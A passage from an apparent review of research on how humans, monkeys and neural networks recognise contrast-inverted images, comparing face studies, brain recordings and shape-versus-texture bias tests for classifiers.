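Vuong and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which Kemp and colleagues tested the two parts of inversion separately. They reversed either the luminance or the hue of colour photographs of faces and kept the other unchanged. These are essentially the luminance flip and the colour flip described earlier. Reversing the luminance made faces harder to recognise, but reversing the hue did not.

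The networks showed a similar pattern, since inverting grey traffic signs harmed their performance about as much as inverting coloured ones. But faces have a fairly narrow range of hues, so hue may be of little use in recognising someone. The result for faces may not hold for fruit or other things that people identify partly by colour.

### Shading, pigmentation and lighting

The luminance of a patch of skin depends on its pigmentation, which here means how much light the skin reflects, and on shading, which comes from the angle between the surface and the light. Inversion reverses the effects of both, so a dark eyebrow becomes light and the shadow under the nose becomes a bright patch.

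Kemp and colleagues attributed the effect to shading. People use shading to work out the three-dimensional shape of a face, and this process ignores hue, which would explain why only reversing luminance impaired performance. Vuong and colleagues object that reversing luminance also reverses the light and dark markings on the skin, so the experiment can't separate the effects of shading from those of pigmentation.

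The best way to separate the effects of pigmentation and shading is to remove the pigmentation. Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information*, first confirmed that negatives make famous faces harder to identify. They then showed people laser scans of faces as plain surfaces with no pigmentation, and people recognised the regular and negative versions equally well. *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* (Thoma, Ward and de Fockert, 2016) describes a complementary experiment by Russell and colleagues, which used faces with similar pigmentation but different shapes. Reversing the polarity had little or no effect on how well people matched these faces. Both results suggest that negatives are hard to recognise mainly because their pigmentation is reversed.

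Vuong and colleagues tested the same faces with and without pigmentation, as well as Greebles, which are computer-generated figures with curved bodies and several protruding parts. Twenty people saw pairs of faces and another twenty saw pairs of Greebles, and they had to decide whether both pictures showed the same individual. Each picture appeared for a fraction of a second, and the two pictures in a pair differed in size and position so that people could not simply compare pixels. The table gives their accuracy on pairs that showed the same individual, and how much they slowed down when one picture was regular and the other negative.

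| Pictures | Same polarity | Opposite polarity | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented faces | 90% | 68% | 110 ms |
| Plain faces | 92% | 76% | 72 ms |
| Pigmented Greebles | 94% | 83% | 60 ms |
| Plain Greebles | 94% | 91% | 42 ms |

The same-polarity pairs included pairs of negatives, so the table shows how much switching polarity worsened performance, not how much looking at negatives did. The effect of switching is the relevant one for comparison with networks, which learn from regular images and then have to classify negatives.

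Someone who became more inclined to answer "different" whenever the polarities differed would lower the scores in the table without being any worse at telling individuals apart. Vuong and colleagues therefore also calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of same-individual pairs that a participant called "same", F is the share of different-individual pairs that they called "same", and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Switching polarity lowered d′ by 0.84 for pigmented faces and 0.51 for plain ones. Pigmentation accounts for a large part of the cost, but shading or some other aspect of shape must matter too.

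For Greebles, the losses were 0.65 and 0.46, and the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Calculating d′ from the average percentages gives nearly the published losses for faces, but a loss of about 0.34 for both kinds of Greeble. The evidence that pigmentation matters for Greebles is therefore weak.

Vuong and colleagues suggest that showing plain faces in negative impaired performance in their study but not in Bruce and Langton's because Bruce and Langton's participants already knew the people. Someone who knows a face well has a better idea of its shape and may be able to compensate.

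Lighting could also explain the conflict. In *Lighting direction affects recognition of untextured faces in photographic positive and negative*, Liu, Collin and colleagues lit plain laser-scanned faces from five directions. People recognised the regular versions better than the negatives when the light came from 60° above, and in one experiment also from 30° above. The negative of a face lit from above looks rather like a face lit from below, which people rarely see. If this resemblance makes negatives harder to recognise, experiments that lit the same faces differently would find different drops in recognition.

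The eyes seem to be especially important. Gilad, Meng and Sinha found that negative faces were easier to recognise when the eye region was restored to regular contrast. *Contrast negation and the importance of the eye region* (2013) builds on this experiment and reports that restoring the eye region again helped people to recognise the faces, whereas restoring only the forehead, nose or mouth did not bring the same benefit. One explanation is that people rely on the eyes being darker than the skin around them. But restoring the eyes also restores their pigmentation and shading, so this explanation doesn't rule out the other two.

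### Objects other than faces

In 1997, Subramaniam and Biederman asked people whether two pictures showed the same face or the same chair. Switching the polarity made people worse at matching faces but not chairs. Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman point out in *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing* that different chairs were as alike as different faces by a measure of similarity based on local edges, so the result wasn't due to the chairs being easier to tell apart.

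Chairs also differ from faces in having straight parts and little variation in pigmentation, so Nederhouser and colleagues made smooth blobs, with and without face-like pigmentation. Switching polarity did not affect how well people matched the blobs, even after long practice. This suggests that the difficulty with negatives is specific to faces, and not simply a result of smooth shapes, pigmentation or experience.

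Vuong and colleagues disagree, because people in their experiment had some trouble with Greebles. They also doubt that Nederhouser's participants were really experts, since they had completed many trials but weren't required to reach a set level of skill. In an earlier experiment, people trained to be Greeble experts were slower than novices to name negative Greebles, which suggests that expertise can make people more dependent on polarity. Preissig, Vuong and colleagues (2003), in *Recognition of familiar objects is impaired by contrast reversal*, also reported that people had more trouble recognising familiar objects in negative.

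The two groups disagree mainly about whether inversion impairs object recognition slightly or not at all. The more recent *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that the impairment is at least smaller for objects than for faces. People had to tell a human face from a macaque face, and a camel from an elephant, in plain grey renderings that varied in pose, size, lighting and background. Inversion harmed performance more for faces than for animals, although the faces had no pigmentation. Marmosets also did worse on negative faces, by a larger margin than people did. This strengthens the case that pigmentation isn't the only cause, but the experiment used only two faces and two animals, so it can't establish a general difference between faces and objects.

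### People and networks on the same faces

If people have trouble with negative faces, a network that also has trouble with them doesn't necessarily process faces differently from people. Researchers have to compare how much trouble each has, ideally on the same images. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) made this comparison in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, using photographs of ten celebrities. They tested people and two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, trained on the FaceScrub photographs.

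All the images were greyscale. Some were slightly blurred, and others were Mooney faces, which contain only pure black and pure white. The table gives the average accuracy of the people and of the two networks.

| Images | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred negatives | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Mooney | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Mooney negatives | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and networks did equally well on the regular blurred faces, so their results on the negatives can be compared directly. People kept about 72% of their original accuracy on the negatives, and the networks kept 25%. Both therefore depend on polarity, but networks depend on it much more.

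Mooney faces have no gradual shading, because every pixel is either black or white. Inverting their colours still lowered people's scores by 23 points. Reversed shading gradients therefore can't fully explain why people struggle with negative images, and the coarse arrangement of light and dark regions must matter too.

These results come from a conference abstract that doesn't report the number of participants or margins of error. AlexNet and VGG19 are also old designs. People have seen celebrities in films, in different lighting and from many angles, while the networks had only still photographs. If the participants knew which ten celebrities to expect, they may also have had fewer names to choose from than the networks. These differences could account for part of the gap on negatives, although they gave people no advantage on the regular blurred faces.

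Jeon and colleagues found another gap that doesn't depend on celebrities. People scored 91% and marmosets 78% at telling human faces from macaque faces. A classifier using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 59%, where guessing would score 50%. The same ResNet-50 reached 92.5% on a similar task with objects. VGG-Face, a network trained on faces, scored almost 99% on photographs of faces but only 57% on the plain images. The images included upside-down faces and unusual lighting as well as negatives, so these scores don't measure the effect of inversion. But they do suggest that a network can recognise face photographs very well without learning much about the shape of a face.

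### How much contrast the brain needs

Brain recordings can show whether a face in a negative image still registers as a face, without anyone having to name it. In *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization*, Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) used EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants watched 12 greyscale pictures a second. Every eighth picture contained a face, and the rest showed animals, plants, buildings and other things. Faces therefore appeared 1.5 times a second, and if the brain responds differently to them, the EEG contains a rhythm at that frequency.

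Fifteen people saw regular pictures and another 15 saw negatives. The researchers varied the contrast from 0.8% to 100% by mixing each picture with uniform grey, much as Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner did for networks. The response to faces appeared at 5.1% contrast for regular pictures and 10.8% for negatives. It reached its full level at 22.6% for regular pictures and 69% for negatives.

The brain therefore needed about twice as much contrast to begin distinguishing negative faces from other things, and three times as much to distinguish them fully. Even then, negative faces produced a weaker response than regular ones. The second group also saw both kinds of picture at full contrast, and their response to negative faces was on average 47% smaller than to regular ones.

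Liu-Shuang and colleagues flipped the pixel values about each picture's mean instead of about mid-grey, so the average brightness stayed the same. The outlines and Fourier amplitudes didn't change either. The likely cause is therefore the reversed pattern of light and dark, although the surrounding objects were also negatives, which may have made the faces stand out less.

The brain might depend on polarity partly because it is a reliable cue to a face. The researchers measured luminance around the left eye and on the left cheek in 700 photographs of people from seven ethnic origins. The eye region was darker than the cheek in all but a few photographs, whatever the person's skin tone. A visual system that uses this regularity can find faces more easily in dim or low-contrast scenes, and its trouble with negatives matters little because people rarely see faces in negative.

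People still process negative faces as faces, at least to some extent. Thoma and colleagues asked people to find and classify a famous face while ignoring another famous face at the edge of the screen. Adding unknown faces to the search normally stops the ignored face from influencing the answer, as if the brain could handle only a few faces at a time. Adding negative faces had a similar effect, so negative faces seem to use the same limited capacity as ordinary ones.

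In some experiments, negative faces are easier to see than regular ones. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* (Webb, 2021) describes one in which upside-down negative faces needed less physical contrast than upright regular faces to appear equal in contrast. Webb suggests that dark regions increase an image's apparent contrast, and that making a negative of a mostly light face creates more of them. Other experiments found no such advantage, so it probably depends on the task and the background. Still, researchers can mistake a difference in how noticeable an image is for a difference in how well people recognise it.

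### Face regions in people and monkeys

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity, and can locate the effect of polarity more precisely than EEG. Yue, Nasr and colleagues used it to study the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces (*FMRI analysis of contrast polarity processing in face-selective cortex*, 2013). The region's response was 26% weaker to negative faces than to regular ones, and every participant showed a decrease. The effect was largely confined to this region and didn't occur with objects that had similar image statistics. The researchers also found an effect of polarity in awake macaques, in the region they consider the counterpart of the human one.

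Yue and colleagues separated the effects of pigmentation, shading and shiny highlights, and found that the response fell only when all three were reversed together. This may partly explain why behavioural experiments that isolate pigmentation or shading have produced conflicting results. However, the region showed no preference for regular polarity when the faces had no texture, whereas people in some experiments found such faces harder in negative. The strength of a region's response evidently doesn't fully measure how well someone recognises a face.

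Harris and colleagues tested more directly whether a brain region treats an image and its negative as the same. They used adaptation, the weakening that usually occurs in a region's response when the same face appears repeatedly. If the repeated face alternates between regular and negative versions, a region insensitive to polarity should still adapt, while a sensitive one should respond as if the face kept changing.

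Mixing positive and negative images had relatively little effect on adaptation in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region associated with expressions. Reversal did significantly affect adaptation in the fusiform face area, which is associated with identity. This agrees with the behavioural results, in which people could match expressions but not identities between positive and negative images. The brain therefore seems to have some representations that tolerate reversal and others that do not, and which kind matters depends on the task.

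### From early vision to late vision

The brain's visual areas form a rough sequence from V1, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to particular objects or faces. The 2025 study *Contrast inversion reveals hierarchical asymmetries of contrast processing* compared this sequence with the layers of convolutional networks. The experimenters showed macaques colour images and their negatives and recorded from neurons along the pathway with Neuropixels, fine probes that record many neurons at once.

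In the monkeys, early visual cortex carried only weak information about contrast polarity. The information became stronger along the pathway and was strongest in IT. In the networks, polarity was strongly represented in the first layer, disappeared in the middle layers and partly returned later.

The first-layer result is expected from the filter algebra, since a rectified edge filter usually responds to only one polarity. V1, by contrast, contains many neurons, called complex cells, that respond to an edge whichever side is lighter, much like the paired filters described earlier. But V1 isn't an exact counterpart of a network's first layer, because its input has already passed through the retina and another relay. The retina has separate pathways for increases and decreases in light, so the brain also starts with signals that depend on polarity.

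The loss of polarity information in the middle layers is consistent with *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which tested VGG-16 and found that units that detected edges of either polarity were rare in the first layer but present by the third. An image and its negative could still produce different responses in the middle layers. Inversion could change the response to each image in a different way, which would hide any general sign of polarity but still cause the network to choose the wrong label.

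Strong information about polarity in IT doesn't prevent recognition either. IT could represent both that an object is a chair and that the image is a negative. The network that Hosseini and colleagues trained to relabel negative digits likewise had to use both shape and polarity. The strong polarity information in IT also fits the fMRI results, since IT includes face-selective regions.

The published abstract gives the order of the effects but not their sizes, and it doesn't name the networks. Until those details can be checked, the study better supports the claim that brains and networks handle polarity at different stages than the claim that imitating the brain's order would improve a network's accuracy on negatives.

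### When people are a fair standard

Traffic signs are the clearest case in which human performance is a fair standard for the networks. Researchers tested people on the same kind of negatives as the networks, and the people's scores fell by less than two points. Human performance is also a fair standard for facial expressions. The outlines contain most of what a person needs to identify a sign or an expression.

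People can probably recognise digits in negative, as they can traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test people on MNIST negatives, but people read dark text on light pages and light text on dark screens every day, and a digit's identity doesn't depend on its brightness. It is reasonable, but less certain, to expect the same for the photographs in CIFAR-10. The experiments with chairs and with camels and elephants suggest that people recognise objects almost as well when their polarity changes, but these used grey images and only a few categories. Colour negatives of small, blurry photographs could be harder, and researchers should measure how much worse people do on them before comparing people with networks.

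People identify faces less accurately in negatives than in regular images, so it would be unfair to require equal accuracy from a network. FaceNet's failure to match faces with their negatives in the *CamPro* experiments is therefore much weaker evidence of an unhuman strategy than a similar failure on traffic signs would be. The fair comparison is with people's scores on the same negatives, and the two networks that Zhao and colleagues tested still scored about 46 points lower than people did.

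## How inversion compares with other tests of shape, texture and colour

The main objection to using accuracy on negatives to measure shape bias is that inversion preserves texture as well as outlines. It leaves every edge in place and reverses its polarity, whether the edge is part of an animal's outline or the pattern of its coat. Accuracy on negatives could therefore be high for a classifier that relies on texture and low for one that relies on shape.

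### A zebra in negative

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. A zebra's flank and a picture of many bottles side by side both fit this definition, but a single bottle doesn't.

Suppose the pixels along a line across a zebra's flank have the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and so on. In the negative they become 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, which is the same pattern shifted by two pixels. If a classifier applies small stripe filters and averages each filter's response over the whole flank, the shift hardly changes these averages, even if each filter responds to only one polarity. The classifier will still label the negative "zebra", although it never used the animal's outline.

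A classifier could recognise the zebra by the outlines of its head and legs, using filters for a dark muzzle and dark hooves against lighter grass. In the negative, the muzzle and hooves are light and the grass is dark, so the filters no longer respond and the classifier fails even though it relies on shape. Kuo's LeNet-5 depended on polarity in much the same way.

The zebra is an easy case for the texture classifier because its light and dark stripes are about equally wide, so inverting them gives nearly the same pattern shifted by one stripe. Inverting a leopard turns its dark spots on a light coat into light spots on a dark coat, and no shift can reverse that change. A texture classifier would need filters that ignore polarity to recognise the inverted leopard. Accuracy on negatives therefore depends heavily on how a classifier handles polarity, which is separate from whether it uses shape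 or texture.

### Setting shape against texture

In a colour-inverted image of a zebra, the outline and the stripes still suggest the same label, so a correct answer can't show which one the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making cue-conflict images, in which the shape suggests one class and the texture another.

Before using cue-conflict images, researchers tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which remove texture. The networks recognised silhouettes much less well than people did, and did even worse on edge drawings. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so the results could reflect unfamiliarity with such pictures. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs because they contain both shape and texture.

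The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 classes such as cat, bottle and truck. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to redraw the objects with the textures, which produced 1,280 images. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

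Ten people each saw an image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. If N_s is the number of answers that match the shape and N_t the number that match the texture, the score is

shape bias = N_s / (N_s + N_t).

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. (This is a different measure from the B of Ritter and colleagues, which compared shape with colour.)

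Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the networks' preference for texture came from their training images. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to favour shape when texture is useless.

They also tested BagNets, networks that process an image only through small windows and can't use the arrangement of distant parts. A BagNet with windows of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on the redrawn images, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. Small patches contain enough information to classify many ImageNet photographs, which helps explain why a network might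 learn little about overall shape.

A BagNet could also show that passing an inversion test doesn't prove a classifier uses shape. If the BagNet's first layer ignored polarity, like Le and Kayal's edge units, it would be exactly as accurate on negatives as on regular images, but it still couldn't detect any shape larger than its windows.

### How augmentation changes the preference

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) identified random cropping as one cause of texture bias in ordinary training. This standard augmentation cuts out part of each photograph and enlarges it. The crop can be as small as 8% of the picture, so it often removes the object's overall outline but keeps its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

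Other augmentations made texture or colour cues less reliable. Hermann and colleagues applied each one to half the training images, then combined several.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With edge (Sobel) filtering | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| With colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
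| With added noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same three, stronger, with larger crops and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network favoured shape even though it wasn't trained on painted images. It was also 5.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard network, so a stronger preference for shape doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on ordinary photographs.

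Colour distortion also improved accuracy on negatives in Le and Kayal's experiments, so it can raise both scores. This doesn't show that the scores measure the same thing. Distorting the colours makes hue less useful, which could separately help a network with negatives and push it towards shape. Running both tests on the same large set of networks would show how closely the scores are related.

### Problems with the cue-conflict score

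The edge-filtering result in the table shows how the shape-bias score can mislead. Filtering raised the share of answers that matched the shape by only 1.1 points but lowered the share that matched the texture by 9.5 points. Most of the rise in shape bias came from the drop in texture matches. If texture matches had stayed at 48.4%, the shape bias would have risen only to 20.9%, not 24.8%.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism more generally. A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises far more of both.

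They also question whether the images show both cues clearly enough. In a study with 88 people, they measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture.

Networks, by contrast, recognised texture more often than shape. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from their full list of labels, the networks identified the texture in 21% of the images on average and the shape in 4%. Restricting the labels to the test's classes raised these figures to 30% and 20%. Much of the apparent recognition in the restricted test therefore came from excluding other answers, especially for shape.

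Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images in 20 classes. It tests shape on classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and texture on classes such as brain coral, instead of mixing the two cues in one picture. It measures how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. Average accuracy rose to 46% for shape and 63% for texture, so the pictures are much easier to recognise. But the shape and texture scores now come from different classes, so some of the difference between them could be because one set of classes is harder.

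*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises two further problems with the original design. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. And people answered by clicking on icons showing outlines of the objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. The gap between 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50 is so large that these problems may not explain all of it, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

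### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression instead of cue conflict. They weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy fell. A classifier can classify by texture when cues conflict because the texture is conspicuous, yet still be accurate without it.

They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
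- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up parts such as wheels and heads.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was between 93% and 97% for all those listed.

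| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

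The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and nearly three-quarters when the shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, so the difference between them suggests that training has a large effect. CLIP came closest to people on all four alterations.

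The 27.6% is weaker evidence of reliance on local shape than it appears, because the alterations aren't equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, with the original image scoring 1. The bilateral filter lowered the texture score to 0.52, while shuffling the tiles of a 6 × 6 grid lowered the shape score to 0.18. Removing half the texture should do less harm than removing most of the shape, even to a network that depends on both equally. The shape score also compares edges at matching positions, so it counts a wheel as lost even if the wheel moves intact to another position.

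Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated tiles meet, and a network may be sensitive to those edges whatever cue it uses. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that some texture remains after smoothing. Their results are still hard to reconcile with a network that uses only fine texture, because each tile in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps all its texture.

Their two texture measures are local variance and the strength of high Fourier frequencies, and inversion changes neither. By these measures, a negative has as much texture as the original, which supports the objection to inversion as a shape test. None of the four alterations reverses light and dark, so a network could score well on all of them and still fail on negatives.

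The cues a network relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images and found that the medical networks relied more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. Colour can be essential, for example, to a diagnosis from a stained tissue sample.

### Whether convolution itself causes texture bias

Burgert and colleagues treat reliance on a cue as something training can change. But Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that texture bias is built into convolutional networks. Their filters cover small areas, which favours local patterns. Pooling then summarises neighbouring responses, which discards some of the exact positions that define an overall shape. Kayyam accepts that augmentation can change how a network behaves, but argues that the underlying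 mechanism remains and that texture bias returns when the data change.

Kayyam also objects to cue suppression because it removes neither cue completely. If a network still recognises a smoothed photograph, it may be using the texture that the filter left behind. This is a fair reason not to conclude from the 79.5% in the table that texture matters little.

To control the cues more closely, Kayyam trained networks to tell squares from circles in 28 × 28 pixel images. Every square contained a grating and every circle contained dots, so either shape or texture was enough to label all 5,000 training images. The figures varied in size and position. Kayyam then tested the networks on 2,000 images under each of four conditions: the usual pairing, the reversed pairing, texture filling the whole image, and shape without texture. Kayyam repeated each experiment ten times.

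The networks were almost perfect on the usual pairing of shape and texture. When the pairing was reversed, they mostly classified by texture, and they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The two kinds of test gave consistent results, which suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because of the images they used.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence about convolution. Kayyam also tested a fully connected network and a vision transformer, and both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A fully connected network has no small filters, so convolution can't be the only reason. The simplest explanation may be that gratings and dots are easier to learn than squares and circles of changing size. The texture-only images also contained more texture than the training images, because the texture filled the whole picture.

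A convolutional network with sparse activations, meaning that few of its units respond at once, relied more on shape. This shows that design can affect how much a network relies on shape. But the advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and Kayyam doesn't present sparsity as a solution.

Hermann and colleagues have stronger evidence that convolutional networks can learn shape. They used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture came from the same alphabet. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This doesn't directly contradict Kayyam's result, because Hermann and colleagues used labels that required a particular cue, while Kayyam's labels could be learned from either. Convolutional networks may therefore use texture when either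 cue would work, even though they can evidently learn shape when the labels require it.

The dispute has limited relevance to negatives, because making a network more sensitive to overall shape wouldn't necessarily make it ignore polarity, and edge units that ignore polarity don't help it combine distant parts of an object.

### Changing only the colour

Tests that keep light and dark unchanged can help explain why a classifier fails on negatives. The simplest is to convert the images to greyscale. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, and Burgert and colleagues measured a loss of less than 8% for every network in the table above. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 also lost far less accuracy on greyscale images than on inverted ones.

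False-colour images are a closer comparison with inversion. They reverse the hues but keep the luminance, like the colour flip described earlier. For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) converted images to a colour space with one channel for luminance and two for colour, multiplied the two colour channels by −1, and converted the images back to red, green and blue. They calibrated the conversion to their monitor and to the sensitivity of the human eye. Clipping affected only 0.34% of the pixels, and changed those very little.

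Six people and three networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) classified the images into 16 classes. People and networks had similar accuracy on false-colour and greyscale images, but people were more accurate under blur, noise and rotation. Changing hues to their opposites therefore didn't, on its own, put these networks at a disadvantage to people. This fits other evidence that reversed luminance causes most of the drop in accuracy on negatives.

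*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image, including false colour. The best models were more accurate than people on the false-colour images, but people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and models make the same mistakes. To check this, the researchers calculated

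error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both are right 95% of the time, for example, e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so even 90% agreement would mean nothing. On false-colour images and eleven other kinds, the more accurate models didn't make more human-like errors. They had learned to handle the altered images, but apparently not by the same route as people.

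*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended colour tests to 32 vision-language models. The researchers took 493 photographs with questions that don't depend on colour and made nine recoloured versions of each, rotating the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated area. A model received credit for a photograph only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

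Scores ranged from 38.7% for the smallest model, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, and 69.9% on the same images with a prompt to reason step by step, so the score depends on more than how well a model's vision handles colour.

It also mixes sensitivity to colour with ordinary mistakes. A score of 70% could come from a model that ignores colour and answers 70% of the questions correctly, or from one that answers each of the ten versions correctly 96.5% of the time with independent errors, because 0.965¹⁰ is about 0.70. Reporting accuracy on the originals and on each recoloured version would distinguish these two cases.

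Turning the hue isn't a pure test of colour either, because it can also change luminance. Let M be the largest and m the smallest of a pixel's three channel values. Liang and colleagues' method keeps M and m fixed, so a half turn replaces each channel value x with M + m − x. Inversion replaces it with 1 − x, and the colour flip with 2Y − x, where Y is the pixel's luminance. When M + m = 1, the half turn gives the same pixel as inversion. Pure blue, for instance, becomes yellow, and its luminance rises from 0.11 to 0.89. But the half turn leaves white, black and grey pixels unchanged, whereas inversion turns white into black. A recoloured photograph can therefore contain some reversed edges, mostly in its strongly coloured areas.

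### The tests side by side

Low accuracy in any of these tests can also mean that the altered images were too unfamiliar. For cue conflict, a pass in the table means that most answers match the shape.

| Test | Effect on the cues | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Keeps outlines and the pattern of texture; reverses luminance, hue and contrast polarity | The classifier tolerates reversed polarity, using shape, texture or both | It depends on polarity, brightness or hue |
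| Cue conflict | Keeps the shape of one class; replaces its texture with that of another | Shape outweighs texture in these images | Texture outweighs shape, perhaps because it is clearer or covers more of the image |
| Silhouettes | Keep the outline; remove texture, colour and inner detail | The outline is enough | The classifier needs at least one of the missing cues |
| Shuffled tiles | Keep texture, colour and small parts; disrupt shape and add false edges | Texture, colour or small parts are enough | It depends on how parts fit together, or the false edges disturb it |
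| Smoothing | Keeps colour and strong edges; removes about half the texture | Shape, colour and the remaining texture are enough | It depends on fine texture or fine detail of shape |
| Greyscale | Keeps shape, texture and luminance; removes hue | Colour isn't necessary | It depends on colour |
| False colour | Keeps shape, texture and luminance; reverses hue | It tolerates the wrong hues | It depends on particular hues |
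| Hue rotation | Keeps outlines and greys; changes hue, and luminance in coloured areas | It tolerates recolouring | It depends on hue or on the luminance of coloured areas |

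## Telling reliance on intensity from unfamiliarity

A classifier may fail on negatives because it uses brightness or colour as evidence for a label, or only because it never trained on anything like them. Low accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and both have good support.

### The case for each explanation

Traffic signs provide the best evidence that networks rely on intensity. A network can rule out many signs by checking whether the symbol or the background is lighter, but when the colours are inverted, this check rules out the correct sign. Inversion preserves the outline, which people use successfully, so a network that fails must be giving the outline too little weight.

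Reliance on intensity could also explain why the first network that Hosseini and Poovendran tested did worse than guessing on negative images of digits. The reversed light and dark would have counted as evidence for the wrong digits.

The case for unfamiliarity is that training on regular images does little to constrain how a network treats very different ones, so accuracy can fall under almost any alteration that the training didn't cover. In Maheshwari's tests, turning photographs upside down greatly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, although it leaves their brightness and colours unchanged. Unfamiliarity also explains why networks that read regular digits equally well have scored so differently on negative ones.

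In their 2017 study, Hosseini and colleagues also trained networks on varying numbers of negatives. Networks already trained on regular images classified negatives better than networks that started from scratch, although the advantage shrank as the number of negatives grew. Training on regular images therefore produces features useful for classifying negatives, even if the network can't use them properly without training on negatives too. But this doesn't rule out reliance on brightness, because a network could keep those features while learning from the negatives to ignore brightness.

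### Where the explanations predict different results

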